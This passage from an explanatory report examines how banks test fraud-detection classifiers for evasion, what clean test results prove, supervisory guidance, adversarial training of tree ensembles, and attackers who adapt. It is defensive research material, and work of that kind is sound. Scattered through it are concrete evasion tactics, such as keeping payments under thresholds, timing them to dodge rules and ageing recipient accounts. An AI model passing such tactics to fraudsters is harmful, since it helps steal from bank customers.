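The classifier has the same gap in both columns, but 7.5% of the frauds in one column and 18.5% in the other have an altered version that gets through the whole system.

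People who know how fraud works should review the remaining cases. They would reject a version that turns a €2,000 theft into a €3 one, for example, because no thief would bother stealing €3. They should also check how many genuine payments look like each case. If there are thousands, the case may not lie in a blind spot.

Suppose 12 of the 15 cases in the first column survive this review, and nine of those 12 are payments under €500 to new recipients after 22:00. The team can treat such payments as a possible blind spot and test it with new cases, built from frauds that it kept out of the search. Without new cases, the team would overestimate how often these payments pass, because the search program kept only the ones that worked.

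The money at risk before the bank notices the problem is roughly

attempts per day · share that pass · average loss · days until detection.

If 60% of the new cases pass and thieves make 30 attempts a day for 14 days, with an average loss of €450 per successful attempt, the bank loses €113,400. With five attempts a day, it loses €18,900. The number of attempts is the least certain input because it depends on whether thieves discover the gap, so the bank should calculate a range of losses. Analysts can check whether thieves have already discovered it by reviewing a random sample of past payments from the region.

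### Published frameworks and tests

Biarese's master's thesis *AdvBench* (Politecnico di Milano, supervised by Carminati) presents software that automates part of this procedure. One module prepares the payment data and computes aggregated features, another trains the fraud classifier, and a third uses a surrogate model to generate attacks. Biarese attacked boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The attacker had full, partial or no knowledge of the target and followed a greedy, medium or conservative strategy.

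Each classifier in the experiment retrained every two weeks on new payments it had classified as legitimate. These could include undetected frauds, so Biarese treats repeated evasion as a form of poisoning. A bank that tests a fixed copy will miss this effect because undetected frauds don't change the copy.

The thesis adapted four gradient attacks and one decision-based attack to bank payments and compared them with earlier methods. Unless the attacker knew everything about the target, the gradient attacks stole far less money than the decision-based ones, even though the frauds they submitted were more likely to pass. This could happen if the gradient attacks produced fewer or smaller payments to submit. A bank that compared the attacks only by evasion rate would have misjudged which ones could steal the most money.

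Biarese attributes the gradient attacks' poor results to a less precise surrogate. That is plausible, because gradient attacks can't use a tree ensemble as the surrogate. If so, the amount stolen depends partly on how good the attacker's copy was, and a criminal with a better one might do more damage. A bank that tests an exact copy of its own model avoids this problem, but it would probably have to add its own rules, authentication and limits to the framework before the results were a useful guide to its losses.

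*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, INFORMS Journal on Computing, 2023) evaluates card fraud models by attacking them with black-box access, and its code is public. This kind of evaluation could suit a classifier that a bank buys from a vendor, since the vendor may keep the parameters and training data secret. Because it tests the detection model, the bank would still have to replay any successful attacks through its other controls.

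The Sony researchers came closer to testing a whole system, since a system in production accepted six of their 44 altered frauds. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could be from about 5% to 27%. Without details of the system, nobody can tell whether the classifier or another part of the system stopped the others. Carminati and colleagues had data from a real bank but ran their attacks offline. Neither study is a bank's or payment firm's own account of testing its live defences. Published results are a poor guide to how common such tests are, because a bank that finds a gap has good reason to keep it secret.

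### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team draws 300 frauds at random from some large collection, replays them, and the system catches every one. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, there is a simple rule for n random probes without a miss:

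p < 3/n.

A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This limit applies only to frauds drawn in the same way as the probes. A collection of confirmed frauds already leaves out those that nobody noticed, and a fraudster doesn't choose his payments at random. If w_r is the share of probes that fall in region r and p_r is the miss rate there, random probing estimates the average

Σ_r w_r · p_r,

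while a fraudster who knows the weakest region can achieve

max_r p_r.

The miss rate on random probes can be very different from the miss rate against a fraudster who looks for blind spots. Suppose the system misses every fraud in a region that makes up 0.1% of the collection and catches all the others. There is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that 300 random probes would include none from that region and so find no misses. The team's 1% limit on the overall miss rate would be correct, but a fraudster who found the region would get every payment through.

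Near-copies also weaken the result. If the team makes ten versions of each of 30 frauds, and versions of the same fraud nearly always pass or fail together, the team has about 30 independent probes instead of 300. The limit is then about 10%.

Probing each region separately gives a stronger guarantee but takes more work. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in all of 20 regions, the team can allow each region a 0.25% chance of a misleading result. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, that takes 600 clean probes per region, or 12,000 in total. A computer can score these quickly, but analysts who check 100 payments a day would need 120 days to review them. A fraudster could still find a small weak spot inside a region.

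An algorithmic search that finds no failures doesn't limit how common they could be, because it doesn't sample at random. Even a proof from exact search covers only the classifier, so it can't rule out a failure caused by a delay in the live data. The bank also has to repeat the test after each update, because a retrained model may have different blind spots.

### What supervisors require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly changed the main US supervisory guidance on bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

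The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model broadly enough to include a fraud classifier. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, also counts fraud detection among the uses the framework governs. But the definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and so omits many of the hand-written rules around the classifier. The guidance also recommends checking how models interact and whether they share assumptions or data, which could help a bank notice that two of its models miss the same frauds.

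The Federal Reserve suggests testing a model on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and influence to get the model changed. These experts could decide to attack a fraud classifier, but the guidance doesn't mention adversarial tests, so a bank could follow all of it without running one. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

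Regulators have since shown more interest in banks' use of AI but have not added a requirement of this kind. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks how they used AI in areas such as lending and identity checks, but were not yet telling them what to do. In November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers threats such as poisoning and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its outputs. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework deals with generative AI and AI agents and imposes no new requirements on banks. It therefore has little direct relevance to a boosted-tree classifier.

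The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a defence against evasion. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. They must also limit the harm from feedback loops in systems that keep learning, which could include the effect of training on missed frauds labelled as genuine. *Article 15* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III.

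Fraud detection at banks is largely exempt, however. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. This matters mainly for loan applications, since a model that only scores payments doesn't assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply the exception when fraud detection is the system's main purpose, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. Systems that detect money laundering wouldn't qualify, but most wouldn't need the exception, because they don't help to assess creditworthiness.

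The Act treats fraud against public benefits differently. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include software that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits. The Commission considers this software high-risk because a flag can delay or prevent a payment that someone depends on. So Article 15 will require the developer of a fraud model for a benefits office to consider evasion, but not the developer of a similar model for a bank's loan applications.

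The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires firms selected by authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing of their live systems, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of real attackers against the systems that support critical functions, which can include payments. DORA is mainly about cyberattacks and disruption, and it doesn't specifically require testers to submit payments that might evade a fraud classifier. A bank could add such a scenario to see how its rules, authentication and analysts respond together. But such a test can try only a few scenarios, so the bank would still need an offline copy to search thousands of altered payments for ones to try.

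## Whether repairing the gaps makes the classifier safer

In the three-tree example, the classifier stops a late-night payment of €501 to a new recipient but passes one of €499. Suppose a test finds this gap, the bank adds payments of €400 to €500 to the training data, labelled as fraud, and the retrained classifier puts its cut-off at €400. Supporters of such repairs would say that a thief who used to take €499 now gets at most €400, and that enough repairs will make theft unprofitable. Sceptics would say that the gap has only moved down by €100, and that the classifier now also stops honest customers who send €450 to a new recipient late at night.

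Both sides are right about this repair, but they disagree about which effect is larger in real classifiers and about whether closing one gap opens others that nobody has tested.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it resists similar attacks. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the model's error J on the records as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each record:

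min_θ Σᵢ max_{x̃ ∈ R(xᵢ)} J(θ, x̃, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label and R(xᵢ) is the set of records that an attacker could reach from xᵢ within a budget. For a genuine payment, R(xᵢ) can contain just the payment itself, since honest customers aren't trying to evade anything.

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is the training. If J is −ln(score) for a fraud, the €501 payment adds 0.24 to the total error. If the thief can lower the amount by €2, the worst version is the €499 payment, which adds 8.1 instead, so training has to raise that payment's score to reduce the total. The worst version may change whenever the model does, so the algorithm has to alternate between attacking and training.

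This works well for neural networks, where a few gradient steps produce an attack. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient. Exact search could instead find the worst version of each fraud, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* notes that it can take up to an hour for a single record. At that rate, attacking 2,000 frauds once would take 83 days on one machine, and the model would then need another round of attacks.

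Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead changed how the algorithm chooses each test in a tree. Ordinary training picks the feature j and cut-off η with the highest value of S, a measure of how well the test separates the classes. Their method picks

(j*, η*) = argmax_{j,η} min_{I′} S(j, η, I′),

where I′ ranges over every version of the records at that point in the tree that an attacker could produce by moving each feature by at most ε. Only records within ε of the cut-off can cross it. Trying every combination of crossings would still take exponential time, so the researchers use approximations.

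In an invented example, 100 frauds and 100 genuine payments reach the same point in a tree. Testing whether the amount is over €500 catches 90 of the frauds and flags 10 genuine payments, so it sorts 90% of the payments correctly. Testing whether the recipient's account is less than a week old catches 75 frauds and flags 15 genuine payments, which gives 80%. Ordinary training would choose the amount test. But if 70 of the frauds are for €501 to €600 and thieves can take €100 less per payment, the amount test then catches only 20 frauds and its accuracy falls to 55%. The accuracy of the account-age test stays at 80%, so robust training would choose that test.

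TREANT, one of several later refinements of this idea, is described in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). It lets users write rules for what an attacker can change, which would suit a bank, but it has to run a slow solver for every test it considers. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that exact methods still require too much computation for boosted trees and that only approximate ones are practical.

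### Feedzai's test on card payments

The most relevant experiment comes from Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) trained boosted trees on attacks that begin by changing the raw payment. Their software then updates the aggregated features to match, so lowering a payment also lowers the hourly sum, and switching to another stolen card resets the card's 24-hour count to 1.

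Changes in timing are harder to account for because they alter which payments fall inside each window. Recomputing every window during training would take too long, so the researchers estimated the new values. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, they looked up the average for the new hour. For small groups, such as one card's payments, they trained separate models to predict the new value. Dropping the features that these models predicted badly did not noticeably weaken the classifier.

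The data came from a payment processing network and included about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. This share is high because the researchers kept every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others. They trained on ten weeks of payments, used the next four to tune the method and tested on the six after that. After interviewing fraud experts, they gave each kind of change a cost on a scale that adds up to 100:

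| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

The training software attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, updated the trees and repeated the process. Each attack tried every permitted change, kept the one that lowered the score most, and continued from there.

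Melo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1. This is the average recall over all thresholds that flag at most 1% of genuine payments. Random guessing would score 0.005, and the ordinary classifier scored 0.42.

According to the paper's summary, the method "can prevent about 30% performance drops under moderate attacks". The 30% is the share of this score that the ordinary classifier lost when attacked, which would lower the score from 0.42 to about 0.29. The figure doesn't mean that adversarial training caught 30% more frauds, or that the adversarially trained classifiers lost nothing under attack. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary classifier did no better than guessing.

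The summary also reports that, without an attack, the trained classifiers scored less than 7% lower than the ordinary one. The loss ranged from 4% to 7%, so a score of 0.42 would fall to between 0.39 and 0.40. It was largest for the classifiers trained on the strongest attacks. While tuning the method, the researchers saw a loss of only about 1%, so a bank that measured the loss on its tuning data might underestimate it.

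Training on stronger attacks did not always give better protection. A classifier trained on attacks costing up to 30, too little to change the card, resisted small attacks better than classifiers trained on larger attacks. This suggests that a bank has to decide which attacks it most wants to stop.

The results are good evidence that adversarial training can work on real payments with aggregated features. But the attacker in the tests could see the classifier's scores and used the same kinds of change as in training. Melo and colleagues also describe their costs as illustrative. They suggest testing the method on data from before and after a known change in fraudsters' behaviour, which would show whether it protects against changes that nobody simulated.

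### What protection costs in false alarms

The penalty can be much higher than 7%. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* trained boosted trees to detect links to harmful websites on Twitter. It sorted each change by how much it would cost a spammer. Using fewer hashtags costs almost nothing, while spreading pages over more servers that ignore complaints is expensive. Robust training then allowed larger changes to the cheap features than to the expensive ones. The table shows one series of models, each tested with an exact search for the cheapest evasion.

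| Change allowed to the cheapest features in training | Harmless links wrongly flagged | Cost of evasion, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.89% | 1 |
| 8% of their range | 2.05% | 9.9 times |
| 12% | 4.09% | 10.6 times |
| 20% | 4.10% | 6.4 times |
| 28% | 4.25% | 4.3 times |
| 32% | 9.62% | 3.4 times |

The model with the 10.6-fold gain, which the paper's abstract gives as its main result, flagged more than four times as many harmless links as the ordinary model. If a bank's false alarms rose in the same proportion, the 4,990 in the earlier example would become about 22,900. The 8% setting gave nearly the same protection with half as many false alarms. Beyond 12%, allowing larger changes in training made the models easier to evade without reducing false alarms, perhaps because no test could separate the classes well once so many records could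 cross it.

Accuracy can hide this damage. On another dataset in the same paper, where about 90% of cases were negative, a robust random forest was 92% accurate even though it seldom predicted the positive class and the area under its ROC curve was only 0.75.

Whether added robustness justifies the loss in ordinary performance depends partly on how many fraudsters adapt. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes this point about malware, since probably only some malware writers change their code to avoid detection. Its method, GROOT, has a setting ρ for the share of records that an attacker moves, so the user can balance the two.

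Suppose an ordinary fraud classifier catches 80% of unaltered frauds and 50% of altered ones, while a repaired one catches 76% and 70% and raises the same number of false alarms. If a share ρ of all frauds are altered, their recall is

80% − 30%·ρ for the ordinary classifier, and 76% − 6%·ρ for the repaired one.

The repaired classifier is better when ρ exceeds 4/24, or about 17%. Evidence that real attackers prefer simple tactics suggests ρ is often below that level. But a low ρ today offers little reassurance if a gap is easy to exploit, because ρ could rise quickly once one group finds the gap and others copy the method.

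### What FraudBench found about defences

Zeng and colleagues compared defences on four financial datasets. For the first three in the table, the attack kept every record valid and changed only fields that an attacker could influence. The fourth, the real card data, has scrambled features, so there were no rules to enforce. The figures are PR-AUC under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
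|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Real card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training made the largest difference on the loans. The trained network under attack scored slightly higher than the original network without an attack, both on the loans (where the original scored 0.308) and on the online payments (0.433). An attack is unlikely to improve a model's ranking, so adversarial training probably did little or no harm to performance on ordinary records in these two datasets. This can't be confirmed from the table, which gives no scores without an attack. The gain on the online payments is also small compared with the variation between runs.

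Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It did not improve results on the loan dataset and made them worse on the others. The attack moved each numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so nearly all altered values stayed within the limits. Clipping may have worsened results because it also removes information about genuine extremes, such as a payment far larger than usual.

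The first three columns of results are for the same kind of neural network with different protection. The ensemble is a different model that averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Its score therefore depends on both how well it ranks frauds without an attack and how much worse it ranks them under one. Showing that combining models is a defence would require measuring how much the attack lowers the performance of the ensemble and each of its members.

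On the real card payments, the attack never evaded the undefended network, so the ensemble's score of 0.794 probably reflects better ordinary performance. That score is based on only about ten frauds. On the online payments, the ensemble scored 0.030, slightly below the 0.035 expected from random ranking. Zeng and colleagues describe the column as a comparison between models.

The test favours adversarial training because the researchers used the same attack method, at the same strength, in training and testing. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) varied the training and test attacks separately on Lending Club loans. Training on gradient attacks gave strong protection against gradient attacks, and the more flexible models showed no material loss in performance on ordinary applications. Training on randomly corrupted fields gave less protection, and less of it carried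 over to other attacks.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the model's design. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues trained three neural network designs on loan data in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) and attacked each with gradient steps and evolutionary search. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 66% for the first design and from 14% to 71% for the second, but only from 7% to 15% for the third. A bank therefore can't assume that a repair that worked on one model will work on another.

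They also gave the search more attempts. On the loan data, this made almost no difference to the first two designs after adversarial training. On a dataset of phishing websites, the first design's accuracy fell from 83% to 56% with four times as many attempts, and to 40% with sixteen times as many. So a repair can look successful because the search had too few attempts.

For tree ensembles, a simpler approach is to attack the finished model, add the altered records to the training data and retrain. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this with Square Attack on cybersecurity data, adding altered records equal to a quarter of the training set. Retraining lowered accuracy without an attack by only 0.001, but it lowered accuracy under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients, from 0.977 to 0.928.

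According to the paper, ZOO worked better after retraining because the trees' scores changed more gradually, which gave it a direction to follow. It had hardly worked on the original trees because their scores were flat between cut-offs. The original trees may have been just as vulnerable in the places ZOO now found, so retraining may not have moved the gap from one attack to another.

There is clearer evidence that repairing one gap can open another. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method that trained boosted trees on images with only a few altered pixels. The trees became harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but noticeably easier to fool by making small changes to many. Similarly, a bank that trained its classifier only on frauds with altered amounts could become more vulnerable to a thief who makes small changes to the amount, the hour and the device.

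### Learning from confident errors

A bank that pays people to find frauds its classifier confidently passes will want to add those cases to the training data. A few dozen cases have little effect among millions, so the bank may add many copies of each. Attenberg and colleagues warn that oversampling large mistakes can be "catastrophic for learning". In their example, extra copies of the outliers in a linear regression pull the line away from the other points. They also give boosting as a counterexample, because it gains a great deal by putting more weight on the cases that the current model gets wrong.

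Whether copying does harm depends on how many genuine payments look like the new frauds. Suppose testers find 20 frauds in a region where the bank has records of only ten genuine payments. Two-thirds of the payments there are now fraudulent, so adding each fraud once may be enough to raise the score above 0.60, the threshold for review, if the classifier can separate the region from its surroundings. If the region has 10,000 genuine payments, the bank would need 750 copies of each fraud to reach the same score:

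20 · 750 / (20 · 750 + 10,000) = 0.60.

Analysts would then have to review all 10,020 payments to find 20 frauds. The low score was right for nearly all of those payments, but the bank lacks a feature that separates the frauds from the rest.

Later experiments, most of them on text, found that learning from confident errors can help. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) had people write posts to fool a hate speech classifier, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process over several rounds. The share of posts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last. The people kept looking for new weaknesses, so this drop is better evidence of improvement than a test on the old posts would be. Across all rounds, the classifier had more trouble with indirect hostility than with open threats.

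Lippmann and colleagues reduced confident errors by retraining a classifier on texts written by people and a language model. They noticed that retraining also changed the classifier's confidence in general, and that their method lowered the number of very confident predictions, so part of the fall in confident errors may have come from lower confidence overall rather than better decisions. The scores became better calibrated, meaning that they matched the actual error rate more closely, which is useful in itself. But if a fraud classifier's scores shifted in this way, the bank would have to reset its thresholds before it could tell whether the repair had caught any more fraud.

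Another method looks for the errors in live data. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (2021) adds a sample of live records to the training data, then uses cross-validation to find records that belong to none of the known classes. In its best reported result, the method narrowed a performance gap by 41%. It suits fraud that looks unlike anything in the records, but would be less likely to find a fraudster who copies ordinary payments.

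### Repairs outside the classifier

A bank can also leave the classifier unchanged and write a rule for the region that testers found. Suppose that region is payments under €500 to new recipients after 22:00, and that 20 of the 2,000 such payments each month are fraudulent. A rule that sends them all to analysts leaves every other payment's score unchanged, and staff can withdraw it if it causes trouble. But a team that checks 100 payments a day would need 20 days each month to review them, and the rule's cutoffs are as sharp as those in the three trees. A thief who learns of the rule can avoid it by paying at 21:55. A wider rule would force him to change his plans more, but it would also stop more genuine payments.

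An extra authentication step shifts the work to customers. If 2% of the 1,980 honest customers gave up when asked to confirm, the bank would lose about 40 genuine payments a month. In return, it could stop up to 20 frauds of €450 each, or €9,000 in total. The step would not stop a fraudster who has persuaded the customer to confirm the payment, but holding the payment until the next morning might give the customer time to reconsider.

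The third option is to rely more on features that a fraudster can't change. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on online payments, few valid evasions remained once the attack could no longer change the internal fields. A bank could aim for this by adding features such as how many other customers have paid the recipient. This repair requires retraining the classifier, but it can protect against attacks nobody has tried yet because it doesn't depend on a list of known ones.

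Few features are impossible for a thief to change, though. He could age a recipient's account by waiting, or send small payments to it from other accounts that he controls. Both take time and leave a trail that the bank can investigate. How hard a feature is to change is therefore a better guide than whether it is classed as mutable or fixed.

### Attackers who adapt after the repair

A repair should be tested against an attacker who knows that something has changed and starts again. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) ran such a test on simulated influence campaigns. It trained detectors in four ways and froze them, then trained new attackers against each one for 100 rounds from three different starting points. The table shows the highest share of attackers' activity that each detector missed.

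| How the detector was trained | Worst miss rate against new attackers |
|---|---|
| Without adapting attackers | 81% |
| Together with one type of attacker | 64% |
| Against a varied group, in random order | 37% |
| With the full method, in which both sides adapt | 23% |

The detector trained with one type of attacker missed 31% of activity when new attackers started from that type, but 41% and 64% when they started from the other two. This supports the sceptics' doubts about narrow repairs. The last two rows support the other side, because detectors trained with varied attackers also did better against new ones. However, the test limited how much the attackers could practise, so attackers with more practice might do better against any of the four detectors.

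Another experiment simulated players who cheat in a video game with software that reveals hidden information. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025) compared a detector that kept learning with one that stayed fixed while the cheater learned. Against the fixed detector, the cheater could keep changing its play in the same direction, and it won more for the same risk of detection. A bank that repairs its classifier once and then leaves it alone would be in a similar position.

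Neither test used payments. Lunghi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fraud research still lacked proper assessments of the risk from fraudsters who adapt. Feedzai's researchers come closest to such an assessment. After training each classifier, their software searched for new attacks on it, but only using the kinds of change the researchers had listed.

Real fraudsters should take longer than these simulated attackers to find the next gap after a repair, because they get far fewer attempts and may lose a stolen card with each failure. But they can also get around the repair by abandoning card theft and persuading customers to send the money themselves, which no attacker in these simulations could do.
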